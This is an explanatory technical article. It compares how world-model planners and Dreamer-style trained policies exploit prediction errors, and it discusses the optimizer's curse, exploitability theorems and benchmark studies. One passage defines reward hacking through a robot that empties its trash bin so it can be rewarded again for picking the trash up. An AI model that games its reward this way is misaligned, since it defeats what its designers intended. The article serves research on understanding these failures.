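# Whether trained policies exploit errors in a learned model less than planners that search at every decision

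## Two ways to act on a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to decide how to act. Two methods are common. A planner can search before each action, running many candidate action sequences through the predictor and executing one with a good predicted outcome. Alternatively, a training procedure can use the predictor beforehand to optimize a second network that maps each situation directly to an action.

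Both methods favor actions that the predictor rates highly, but the predictor sometimes rates an action highly by mistake. Favoring an action because of such a mistake is called model exploitation. It is hard to judge which method is more prone to it without knowing in some detail how each one works.

### A model and the data behind it

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a robot's workspace or a simulation of one. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a new state follows together with a number, the reward. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

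return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1.

A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. In PushT, a small simulated task that recurs in this literature, a round pusher has to shove a T-shaped block across a plane into a goal position. The state consists of where the pusher and the block are and how the pusher is moving, and an action shifts the point toward which the pusher steers.

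A learned model, or world model, is a network that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. Many models work on a compressed description of the state instead of raw images. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) use an encoder that reduces each 224-by-224-pixel camera frame to a vector of 192 numbers, the latent state, and a predictor that estimates the next vector from the preceding ones and the action. They train both parts on recorded trajectories, chiefly by penalizing the squared distance between the predicted vector and the vector the encoder computes from the real next frame. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces an imagined rollout, a trajectory the model generates without interacting with the environment.

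The training objective for such a model counts errors only on transitions that are in the data. Given a state and action unlike any of these, the network still outputs a prediction, but training never checked that prediction against a real outcome. A world model therefore predicts well near its training data and worse away from it, as Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Search or Scoring?*. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, make the same point about planning, which may query the model on state-action pairs absent from its training data. The data can also be less varied than their size suggests. The public PushT set holds nearly 19,000 trajectories, but according to Jia and colleagues these come from 185 demonstrations, each in 101 noisy variants.

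Errors also grow along a rollout. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so after a small early error, later predictions start from states that are slightly wrong and perhaps unlike anything in the data. Maes and colleagues turned imagined rollouts of a robot arm moving a cube back into pictures, and found that the general layout survived but finer details, such as the orientation of the gripper, faded at longer horizons.

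### One decision by search

The usual search method for this kind of planning is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which was developed in the 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events. On PushT, Jia and colleagues run it for 30 rounds, sampling 300 plans and keeping the best 10 in each round. Each plan covers 30 simulator steps, which the model predicts five at a time. Each action is a two-dimensional displacement, so a plan is a list of 60 numbers.

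1. Set up a bell curve for each of the 60 numbers, typically centered on zero.
2. Draw 300 plans from these curves.
3. Run each plan through the model from the current latent state, and score it by how far the predicted end state lies from the encoding of a goal image. A smaller distance is better.
4. Keep the 10 best plans and refit the curves to them, so that the next draws cluster around what scored well.
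5. Repeat from step 2 until 30 rounds are complete.

A single plan therefore requires scoring 9,000 sequences, which takes 54,000 calls to the model at six predictions each. The resulting plan is the average of the last 10 survivors. Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* that the standard search has never scored this average. Their variant instead executes the best sequence it has scored. The standard search also doesn't guarantee the best plan overall, because it narrows in on a region that did well in the early rounds and may never sample a better one.

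These models predict no rewards, so the search uses the distance to a goal image instead of the return. When a model does predict rewards, the search can use them as its score. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes such a planner for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In each of four rounds, the planner rolls out 384 sequences of 25 actions, for a total of 1,536 sequences. It adds up each sequence's predicted rewards, subtracts a penalty for a predicted end of the episode, and keeps the top 48 sequences. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so the last step counts a little less than half as much as the first.

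CEM needs no gradients, which measure how the score would change if each action shifted slightly, but other planners can use them. One baseline in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) computes gradients of its objective through the frozen model and uses them to improve 300 action sequences in parallel for 10 steps.

In model-predictive control (MPC), the agent executes only the beginning of its plan, observes the resulting state, and searches again from there. Pinneri and colleagues describe the common version, in which the agent executes a single action and initializes the next search with the old plan shifted forward by one step. Each search starts from the observed state instead of the model's prediction of it, so prediction errors from the earlier plan do not carry over into the new starting state.

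How often a planner replans is a setting, and it varies more in practice than the textbook description suggests. The LunarLander planner searches again after every action. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) executes the first block of actions before it replans. Maes and colleagues recommend executing only the first few steps of a plan to limit the damage from accumulated errors, but in their own experiments the agent completes the whole plan, 25 environment steps, before it searches again. In their main runs, Jia and colleagues execute all 30 steps of one plan and never replan.

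### One training cycle in imagination

Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, moves the optimization into training. *Dream and Search to Control* (Koul, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds on Dreamer and describes its cycle.

The current policy first acts in the real environment, with random noise added so that it tries new things, and a replay buffer stores what happened. The training procedure then draws sequences of experience from the buffer and fits the model to reproduce the observations and rewards and to predict the next latent state. After this, the model stays fixed while the policy learns.

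The imagined rollouts come next, each starting from a latent state that the encoder computed from stored experience. The policy network, or actor, picks an action, the model predicts the next state and the reward, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps, H. The rollout uses no real observations after its starting state.

H steps are too few to show everything that a behavior leads to, so a further network, the critic, estimates the return still to come from any state. This gives several ways to value an imagined state. One can add up a single predicted reward and the critic's estimate for the state that follows, or two predicted rewards and the critic's estimate after them, up to H rewards. Writing Vᵏ for the estimate with k predicted rewards, Dreamer blends them all:

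V = (1 − λ)(V¹ + λV² + … + λᴴ⁻²Vᴴ⁻¹) + λᴴ⁻¹Vᴴ

With H = 3 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A smaller λ gives the critic more influence and the model's predicted rewards less. The critic and the reward predictions are both learned, so either can be wrong.

Training then adjusts the critic's weights to bring its estimates closer to the blended values, and the actor's weights to make those values larger. The actor's update may use gradients passed back through the model's predictions, as in Dreamer, or only sampled returns, as when *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* trains a controller inside a frozen model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Either way, the update changes a single network that chooses actions in every state, so an adjustment that increases the values in rollouts from one part of the environment can change the actions taken in another.

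The policy then acts in the environment and adds new experience to the buffer, and the cycle repeats. With a fixed dataset, training skips this step, and the policy trains against whatever model could be learned from the data.

After training, the actor's weights are fixed, and the agent acts by encoding the current observation and passing the result through the actor once. It no longer uses the world model to predict ahead. Dreamer still needs part of the model, however, because its actor reads latent states, which the model computes from the previous state, the previous action and the new observation. Maes and colleagues' remark that such an agent no longer requires the world model at test time is therefore right only about predicting ahead.

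### What separates the two

The established names, decision-time planning and background planning, refer to when the planning happens. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define decision-time planning as computation that selects an action for the current state and is repeated for every state the agent meets. Background planning uses simulated experience to improve stored value estimates for many states, well before the agent has to act in any of them. This definition doesn't mention stored policies, but Dreamer stores a policy as well. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a looser definition that covers both value estimates and policies, in which background planning is any planning that does not immediately improve the agent's next decision.

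A method is amortized when the computation spent on optimization is spread over many later uses. Spieler and Behnke call Dreamer "fully amortized" because its policy acts without any search.

| | Planner using CEM and MPC | Dreamer-style trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time of optimization | While acting, at each new plan | During training |
| Object of optimization | One action sequence for the current state | The weights of one network for all states |
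| Model predictions per decision | Often tens of thousands | None beyond the current state |
| Total computation | Grows with the number of plans | Mostly a fixed cost of training |
| Use of the model when acting | Full | Encoding of observations only |

Searching takes far more computation per decision than running a trained policy. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, count 45,000 predictor calls for one CEM plan on the model of Maes and colleagues, whose plans are one stride shorter than those of Jia and colleagues. They replace the search with a network of about 1.5 million weights that produces an action in one pass of 0.71 milliseconds. The network uses 100 to 130 times less computation per decision, even when the computation for each search is spread over the 25 actions it yields. Like Dreamer's policy, the network is amortized, but they fitted it to the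 actions in recorded demonstrations and never optimized it against the model's predictions. It therefore shows how much computation acting without search takes, but we can learn little from it about exploitation.

The total computation depends on how long the agent will be in use. Training that network took about 20 minutes per environment. *WA-JEPA* (2026) reports that a full search on PushT takes roughly 0.8 seconds, with some repeated computation removed, so about 1,500 searches would take as long as the training. This comparison is rough because the two teams used their own hardware. An actor trained in imagination will usually need more computation than that network, because its updates require a steady supply of new rollouts.

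Whoever deploys a planner can also adjust its budget while the agent is running, for each task or even each decision. With 300 candidates per round on PushT, *WA-JEPA* reports 14% success after one round of CEM, at 37 milliseconds per plan, and 94% after ten rounds, at 345 milliseconds. For a trained policy, the corresponding choice is the number of updates the actor receives, which is fixed before deployment.

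The two methods also differ sharply in how widely they share optimization across states. On PushT, CEM adjusts 60 numbers for one situation and then discards them, except for what it carries into the next search by shifting the plan. Its plan for one state doesn't constrain what it does in a different one. An actor has far more adjustable numbers, but it uses the same ones to choose actions in every state, so its behavior in any one state depends partly on training in all the others.

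Many systems combine the two approaches. In TD-MPC2, for example, a trained policy guides a search that still makes 9,216 model evaluations at every step.

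## What counts as exploiting a model error, and how to measure it

A method exploits an error in its model when the error leads it to prefer a behavior that performs worse in the environment than an available alternative. The behavior can be a single plan or a whole policy. On PushT, for instance, a model might predict that a glancing push will slide the block into its goal position, when the block would actually spin away. A planner exploits this error if it picks that push over a slower one that works.

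Informal definitions usually mention only behaviors that the model overrates. *RENEW* (2026), for example, describes a policy that finds transitions the model misestimates and uses them to get high returns that do not carry over to the environment. But a method can also choose a worse behavior because the model underrates a better one. The definition above covers both cases, which look quite different when measured.

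### Failures that are not exploitation

A prediction error does not by itself count as exploitation, because many errors don't change which behavior is chosen. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) demonstrates this in a small gridworld where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Only six of the twelve numbers in the state affect the best course of action, such as those for the agent's position and whether it holds the key. The other six describe distractions, such as a randomly moving object.

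Wang and colleagues added noise to chosen parts of a model's predictions and gave each version to the same planner. Two versions had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes when all the noise was in the distractions, as often as with a perfect model, but in only 37% when most of the noise was in the numbers that matter for the task. Which numbers matter depends on the task. Noise in a color marker did no harm in the original task, but the planner succeeded in only 82% of episodes when the researchers made the color determine which of two goals was safe.

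A planner can also fail because its search never tried a good plan, which Jia and colleagues call a search failure. In what they call a scoring failure, the planner scores a bad plan above a good one. They tell the two apart by scoring a plan already known to work. Only a scoring failure can be exploitation, since in a search failure the better plan would have scored higher. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports frequent scoring failures in two released planners. With a small search on PointMaze, a simulated navigation task, a single plan succeeded 62% of the time. Choosing correctly among the candidates the search had already found would have raised this to 90%.

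A scoring failure can also come from the score itself, which may rank even real outcomes wrongly. For example, two latent states can be close together while the block is still out of place. To distinguish this from a prediction error, one can execute the competing plans and apply the same score to the real final images. If the ranking is now correct, the error was in the prediction.

A badly specified reward is a different problem from a model error. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for each piece of trash it picks up, and it learns to empty the bin onto the floor and start over. A perfect model would predict the high return correctly, and the robot would really earn it. The reward fails to capture what the designer wanted, and researchers call exploiting that gap reward hacking. In model exploitation, the behavior earns less actual reward than an alternative would. An error in a learned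 reward predictor therefore counts as a model error, since comparing its predictions with the environment's actual rewards would reveal it.

### Two policies in opposite orders

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give a formal definition. Write J(π) for the real expected return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under the learned model's transitions, with the same reward function. The environment and the model are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

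J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In other words, some policy scores higher than another under one transition model and lower under the other. This adapts Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, in which the transitions stay the same and the reward functions differ.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that one can recast any case of exploitation as reward hacking, but cannot recast every case of reward hacking as exploitation. Suppose the reward depends only on the action, and each policy always takes one fixed action. An error in the reward function can reverse the order of two policies, but an error in predicting the next state cannot, because the next state has no effect on the return.

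This definition describes what could go wrong, without reference to a planner or a training procedure. A reversed pair does no harm if both policies are bad and the method chooses a third. Exploitation happens in practice only if the method chooses a behavior that the model wrongly ranks above a better one.

Whether reversed pairs exist depends on the set of policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask whether a wrong model can avoid reversing any pair. They exclude two uninteresting cases, where the model gives every policy in the set the same return or ranks them all exactly as the environment does.

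If a model ranks any policies incorrectly, the set of all non-stationary policies, which may follow different rules at different time steps, contains a reversed pair, in which the model and the environment rank two policies in opposite orders. The same is true of any set that contains an open set of stationary policies, meaning some policy together with every policy that has slightly different action probabilities. If some change to a policy raises the return in the environment and lowers it in the model, a small step in that direction and one in the opposite direction give a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two returns always rise and fall together, so the model must rank all the policies correctly. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best return.

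For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues had shown that, under mild conditions, there is always an imperfect reward function that ranks some unequal policies as equal without reversing the order of any. Bhamidipaty and colleagues find that the matching guarantee for transition models fails. In their counterexample, one policy always takes the rewarded action, a second does so in one of two states, and a third never does. The policies rank in that order whatever the transitions are, so no model can make any of them equal or reverse their order. The counterexample therefore disproves the guarantee but doesn't show that exploitation is unavoidable on finite sets, and the general conditions remain an open question.

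### What the theorems imply for a restricted policy

A policy network can represent only some of the possible policies. If it has fewer parameters than the full policy space has dimensions, its policies form a thin surface that contains no open set of that space. The theorem then doesn't apply, but model errors can still change how the policies rank. In one of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' examples, policies differ only in the probability of taking one of two actions, and some wrong models reverse their order. Another wrong model, which mixes the true transitions with uniformly random ones, preserves the order.

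The theorem also does not apply to planners, for a similar reason. A fixed action sequence is a non-stationary policy, but such sequences are only a small part of the set that the theorem covers. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, which most robot tasks do not have. Removing policies from a set can never create a reversed pair, but it can remove the good policies and leave a reversed pair behind.

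Bhamidipaty and colleagues also derive a guarantee that holds for every policy set. It ignores small reversals and excludes only those in which both the environment and the model prefer their favorite by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No such reversal is possible as long as

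1/(1 − γ) ≤ H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that still matter after discounting, and H is the safe horizon. For example, H is 11 when δ = 0.01 and ε = 1. A discount of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10, so no reversal can exceed 1 out of a maximum return of 10. With the same model and a discount of 0.99, the formula allows reversals of nearly 50 out of a maximum return of 100.

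The guarantee is tighter for whichever method looks less far ahead, but otherwise does not distinguish planners from trained policies. It is also hard to use because δ is the model's worst error anywhere, which for a learned network may be close to 1 away from the data. No tighter bound holds in general, but actual reversals can be much smaller than the bound. In the example with one-number policies, a model with δ = 0.81 produced a largest reversal of 0.66, compared with a bound of 8.79. A more accurate model, with δ = 0.64, produced a reversal of 4.35.

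### Three measures that can disagree

Write b for the behavior that a method chooses and b* for the best one available. Two measures concern the chosen behavior:

- optimism gap = Ĵ(b) − J(b)
- real return lost = J(b*) − J(b)

The third measure covers the model's whole ranking and counts inversions, which are pairs of behaviors that the model puts in the wrong order. A plain count gives the same weight to swapping two nearly equal policies as to swapping a good one and a bad one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore uses the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each inversion by the difference in real performance, takes the worst inversion for each policy, and averages these values over all policies.

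The measures can give different results. In an invented example, three behaviors, A, B and C, have real returns of 10, 9 and 4, and the method always picks the one with the highest predicted return.

| Model | Predicted A, B, C | Choice | Optimism gap | Real return lost | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to every return | 15, 14, 9 | A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Underrates A and B | 3, 2, 4 | C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
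| Underrates only B | 10, 3, 4 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model that adds 5 to everything has the largest optimism gap and costs the agent nothing. The model that underrates A and B predicts the return of its choice perfectly, yet the agent loses more than half the return it could have had. Simple algebra connects the two measures:

real return lost = [Ĵ(b) − J(b)] − [Ĵ(b*) − J(b*)] − [Ĵ(b) − Ĵ(b*)]

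The first two brackets measure how much the model overestimates the return of the chosen behavior and of the best one. If they are equal, a method that maximizes predicted return loses nothing. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) makes the same point about rankings, which depend on the difference between two model biases. The last bracket is negative only if the method missed a behavior with a higher predicted return than the one it chose, so it measures how much a search failure adds to the loss.

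The real return lost also depends on which behaviors count as available to the policy. If the policy network cannot represent the best behavior, comparing the policy with that behavior attributes to model error some loss that the network's limits caused. To isolate exploitation, one has to compare the policy with the best behavior its network can represent, and report separately how far that behavior falls short of the best overall.

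Robotics studies have found value errors both with and without inversions. *PrimeSim* (2026) tests two world models on eight robot policies whose success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. One model's estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and it ranked all eight policies correctly. The other model's estimates were off by 8.3 points on average. It underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points and ranked several policies in the wrong order. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model underestimated success rates but still ranked eight policies accurately.

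These studies tested fixed policies that nobody had optimized against the world model being evaluated. A model that ranks such policies well may rank policies less well once an optimizer searches for behavior that the model overrates. Few studies measure performance under that kind of search. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent work on generative world models essentially never reports exploitation.

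### Two measurements of optimism

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) measured the optimism gap of several planners that share a model. A simulated robot earns rewards for moving toward and reaching goals, and an episode ends as soon as the robot touches a hazard. The sampling planners use CEM or MPPI, a similar method that gives better-scoring sequences more weight. The others use successive convex programming (SCP), which follows the model's gradients and solves a series of simplified versions of the planning problem. One SCP planner starts from its own previous plan. Another also runs a small MPPI search and starts from whichever plan is better.

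Younger found nearly equal optimism in every planner, although a planner that follows gradients might be expected to find more of the model's errors. With plans of 10 steps, predicted returns exceeded real ones by 2.05 to 2.19 on average. The gap was 2.20 to 2.44 at 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30, but each horizon had its own model, so something other than plan length may have caused the increase. These gaps are large, given that the SCP planner with a sampled start earned only about 1.3 per episode on the easier task.

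Younger attributes the gap to the value function, the critic applied at the end of each plan. Its training penalized underestimates more than overestimates, by 7 to 3, so that it would reflect the better actions in the data. If this raises every plan's predicted return by a similar amount, it doesn't affect which plan is chosen, as with the model that adds 5 to everything. This remains a guess because Younger did not measure the return lost relative to the best available plan.

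The measurement also leaves out most failures. To see enough of the real return, Younger used only steps with at least 299 more steps left in the episode, but about two thirds of the hazard contacts happened within the first 300 steps. A small gap also did not mean good behavior. The SCP planner without a sampled start had the smallest gap at 10 steps but failed in 58% of episodes in the main comparison, against 21% with a sampled start. The extra failures seem to come from the search, since the two planners differ only in where they start.

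Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and real returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a controller has to swing a two-link pendulum upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and they conclude that the policy may not exploit the model. They suggest that the short prediction horizon and constant replanning explain this. They plot the differences but don't give numbers, and they make this comparison only on Acrobot Swingup.

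Another of their experiments shows why a small gap is weak evidence. They trained TD-MPC2 without its planner on Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog has to run. The resulting agent estimated the value of its own behavior fairly accurately but performed worse than versions trained with planning. When they tested its value function on the actions of a much stronger policy, the predicted values were far too low and almost the same for every episode. Its training had apparently not included the actions that lead to high returns.

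### What a fair comparison holds equal

Neither measurement sets a planner against a trained policy. In such a comparison, several things besides the optimizer can change how much exploitation appears.

To compare a trained policy with a planner, both must use the same model with the same trained weights, since two networks can fit the same data and be wrong in different places. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) has a suitable design: it keeps the same saved models while switching between planners, then replaces planning with an actor and critic trained in imagination. The paper aims to compare models, though, and the difference between them disappeared under both methods.

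The data matter most when the model keeps learning. An agent that tries an overrated behavior collects experience that can correct the error, so two agents that gather their own data soon have different models. On Dog Run, TD-MPC2's value errors on the stronger policy's actions were much smaller after training with a sampling planner, which Spieler and Behnke attribute to better exploration. Training both agents on the same fixed dataset removes this difference, but it also prevents them from correcting errors with new experience, so the result may not apply to agents that continue to learn.

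The planner and the policy must also have the same objective. A planner that minimizes the distance to a goal image is sensitive to different model errors than a policy that maximizes predicted reward. The objective includes any penalties. Spieler and Behnke's planner, for example, subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement among several value networks. A policy trained without this penalty could exploit the model more than the planner does, even if the timing of the optimization had no effect.

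Prediction errors can accumulate over more steps when the horizon is longer, but shortening the horizon makes the return estimate depend more on the critic. In Spieler and Behnke's experiments, Dreamer uses imagined rollouts of 15 steps and TD-MPC2 plans only 3 steps ahead, so a direct comparison of the two would partly reflect their different horizons.

The policy and the planner must share a critic, but this does not make the comparison completely even. A critic often estimates the return of the actor it was trained with, and *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) points out that a planner can behave differently from that actor. The planner then relies on estimates for behavior it will not follow. Testing both methods with and without the critic would show how much of the result depends on the critic.

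Finally, a comparison can match methods on either computation or the predicted return they achieve. The amount of computation alone can change which method fails less often. On Younger's easier task, CEM with 512 sequences per round failed in 18% of episodes, against 20% for the SCP planner with a sampled start. When CEM used 128 times as many sequences to match SCP's computing time, it failed in 26%. Each figure comes from only 120 episodes, so the reversal may be due to chance. Matching computation for a trained policy also requires choosing how many decisions to spread its training computation over.

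Comparing methods at equal computation can make a weak optimizer look better than it is. A policy that has barely raised its predicted return has had little opportunity to find the model's errors, and its optimism gap may be small for that reason alone. The alternative is to stop both methods at the same predicted return and compare their real returns in the environment. The method with the larger optimism gap then necessarily has the lower real return, so the two measures agree on which is worse. But unlike a comparison at equal computation, this doesn't test how far each method would exploit the model's errors with the amounts of computation people actually use.

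## Why searching harder can select larger errors

A planner compares the predicted outcomes of many plans and keeps the plan with the best predicted outcome. The more plans it compares, the more chances it has to choose one because of a prediction error. This is the main theoretical reason to expect planners to exploit errors in their models.

A plan's predicted value is its real value plus an error that differs from plan to plan. The search selects the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can rank first because it is good or because its error raised its score. The selected plan's error therefore tends to be positive, even when the errors average zero across all plans. As the search considers more candidates, the most extreme errors become larger, and the selected plan's expected error grows with them.

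Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied it in decision analysis, where someone who estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate will still, on average, get less value than estimated.

### How large the bias gets

In the simplest case, N plans are all equally good, and their errors are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a large threshold t, the chance that any one error exceeds t is roughly e^(−t²/2σ²), so about N times this number of plans have errors above t. The largest error should lie near the threshold where that count falls to one:

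N · e^(−t²/2σ²) = 1, which gives t = σ√(2 ln N).

The formula gives an expected maximum error of 3.4σ for the 300 plans in a single CEM round, 4.3σ for the 9,000 plans in a full PushT search, and 4.6σ for a search four times as large (36,000 plans). These figures are somewhat too high because the formula leaves out a factor that makes large errors even rarer. The exact expected maximums are about 2.9σ, 3.8σ and 4.2σ.

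Either way, the bias grows slowly with the number of plans searched. Going from 9,000 plans to 36,000 adds only about 0.3σ, and the first 300 plans already produce about three quarters of the bias at 9,000. Searching slightly fewer plans therefore does little to reduce it.

### From an inflated score to a worse choice

When all plans are equally good, picking one with an inflated score creates an optimism gap but doesn't make the agent's real result any worse. If the plans' real values instead follow a bell curve too, with standard deviation τ, and are independent of the errors, then on average a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's scoring lead over a typical plan is real, and the rest is error. When σ and τ are equal, going from 9,000 to 36,000 plans raises both the winner's real value and its optimism gap by about 0.2σ.

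Under these assumptions, a larger search makes the planner both more optimistic and better. The optimizer's curse alone therefore doesn't explain why more search would make an agent perform worse. That would require errors that behave differently from those in the simple case.

The model's errors might have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but still matter. If the chance of an error above t falls only as 1/t³, the largest error among N plans grows with the cube root of N. Quadrupling the number of plans then multiplies the largest error by 1.6, compared with 1.07 for bell-curve errors at this size. If the plans' real values still follow a bell curve, a large enough search selects a plan almost entirely for its error, and that plan's real value falls back toward the average.

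Searching harder is much safer when errors are bounded. *HaM-World* (2026), which presents a world model with a physics-inspired latent state, notes that if no score is off by more than ε, the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, however many plans the search compares. This is because the best plan's score can be at most ε too low and the chosen plan's at most ε too high. For errors with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, Jia and colleagues prove a similar limit of 2σ√(2 ln N) on the expected loss, assuming that the errors are independent of the plans' real costs and that the set of candidates is fixed in advance.

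An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change which plan is chosen, so σ should measure only the error that varies between plans. This can be fairly small. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, Jia and colleagues executed a pool of plans for each task and found that the plans in a pool typically shared 64% of the squared prediction error. Similar plans are also likely to have similar errors, so searching 9,000 plans gives fewer than 9,000 independent chances of a large error.

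But CEM samples each round's plans near those kept from the previous round, not from a fixed set, so the search can move into regions where the errors are larger. In the RoboCasa pools, the prediction error tended to increase with a plan's distance from the nearest demonstration. A search that moves away from the data may therefore raise σ, which could matter far more than the slow growth of √(2 ln N).

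A search that follows gradients has no obvious N. It moves a plan in the direction that raises the score fastest, which depends on the slopes of both the error and the real value. Where the model's error is steep, a few steps could reach an error that random sampling would almost never find.

*World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) measured how much one mistaken selection affects the rest of a CEM search. The experiment used six separately trained models for each of two simulated tasks, Walker and Cheetah, in which jointed bodies have to walk or run. Every search ran for four rounds of 256 plans and kept 32 per round. In one copy of the search, the 32 plans that had done best in the simulator replaced the first 32 survivors. The learned model scored everything after that, as in the original search. The final plan from the copy had a lower real cost for all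 12 models.

An early ranking error can therefore affect the result three rounds later. The effect may be unusually large here because these models ranked plans poorly. On average across the four kinds of model that Cai and colleagues examined, a model ordered a pair of last-round plans correctly 50% of the time on Walker and 52% on Cheetah, when guessing would give 50%.

### Testing planners with known solutions

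To find out whether real planners fail because of such errors, Jia and colleagues built tasks with known solutions. They replayed 30 steps of actions from a recorded demonstration and used the final image as the goal, so the demonstrated actions reach the goal by construction. When CEM failed on a task, they checked whether the planner's own cost was lower for the demonstrated actions than for every plan CEM had tried. If it was, they counted a search failure. If not, they counted a scoring failure.

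The tests covered two released world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which both predict the features that a pretrained network extracts from future images. On PushT, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures, meaning that the model would have ranked the right plan first but CEM never sampled it. The same was true of 19 of 25 failures on Wall, where an agent must pass through a door to reach its goal.

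On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button, none of the 67 failures with DINO-WM or the 85 with JEPA-WM was a search failure. The 25 failures on RoboCasa, where the two models had been trained on data from real robots, were not search failures either.

A direct check on PushT supports the probe's labels. For 64 development tasks, Jia and colleagues executed 900 of CEM's 9,000 plans in the simulator. CEM had failed on 20 of these tasks, and choosing perfectly among the 900 plans would have solved only three of them. They were the same three that the probe had labeled as scoring failures.

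On Metaworld, the cost function worked well when applied to the image that each plan really produced. It separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. On predicted images, the same function's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. The ranking was therefore poor because of errors in the predictions.

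These errors also follow the pattern the optimizer's curse predicts. Jia and colleagues compared methods that relied on DINO-WM to different degrees when selecting plans for the same 112 Metaworld tasks. Two of the methods took a 30-step excerpt from stored demonstrations, chosen so that the hand's start and end positions roughly matched the task.

| Plan executed | Plans the model compared | Median predicted cost | Median real cost | Tasks where the real cost was higher | Tasks solved |
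|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest demonstration excerpt | None | 0.63 | 0.45 | 16 | 72 |
| Best-scoring of 100 excerpts | 100 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 38 | 78 |
| CEM's best-scoring final plan | 4,500 over 15 rounds | 0.32 | 0.63 | 94 | 44 |

Plans chosen without the model mostly turned out better than predicted, while CEM's plans mostly turned out worse. CEM's plans had the lowest predicted cost but the highest real cost. In one task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of plans, because demonstration excerpts resemble the training data, whereas CEM can combine actions that no demonstration contains.

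### More search, and worse models

If failures on PushT come from the search and those on Metaworld from the model, a larger search should help only on PushT. Jia and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of plans CEM samples per round from 300 to 1,200.

| | Tasks solved, normal search | Tasks solved, fourfold search | Correlation between changes in predicted and real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
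| PushT, DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.51 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 | −0.10 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 | −0.02 |

The correlations are more informative than the success counts. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost of CEM's best plan in 108 of 112 tasks with each model, but these reductions were unrelated to the results in the simulator. With DINO-WM, the median real cost rose slightly, from 0.628 to 0.667. On PushT, lower predicted costs tended to come with lower real costs. The difference between the environments is statistically clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM.

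The Metaworld results don't show that a larger search does harm. With the larger search, DINO-WM solved 11 tasks it had previously failed and failed 13 it had previously solved, a difference well within chance. JEPA-WM gained 15 tasks and lost eight, although in nine of the 15 the hand or the object ended within half a centimeter of the limit for success. Because the optimizer's curse grows so slowly with the size of the search, a search four times larger might not do much harm anyway.

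Shrinking the search didn't solve the problem either. On 28 Metaworld development tasks, cutting CEM from 300 to 30 plans per round reduced DINO-WM's successes from 13 to 9 and JEPA-WM's from 11 to 8. Every failure was still a scoring failure, in which a search of only 450 plans found one that the model ranked above the known solution.

Enlarging a CEM search changes which plans it considers as well as how many. To vary only the number, Jia and colleagues had each model choose from random subsets of a fixed set of plans they had already executed. On PushT, DINO-WM picked a successful plan in 69% of tasks when it could choose from all 900 candidates. Only 73% of the tasks had a successful candidate, so better choices could have added only about 4 percentage points.

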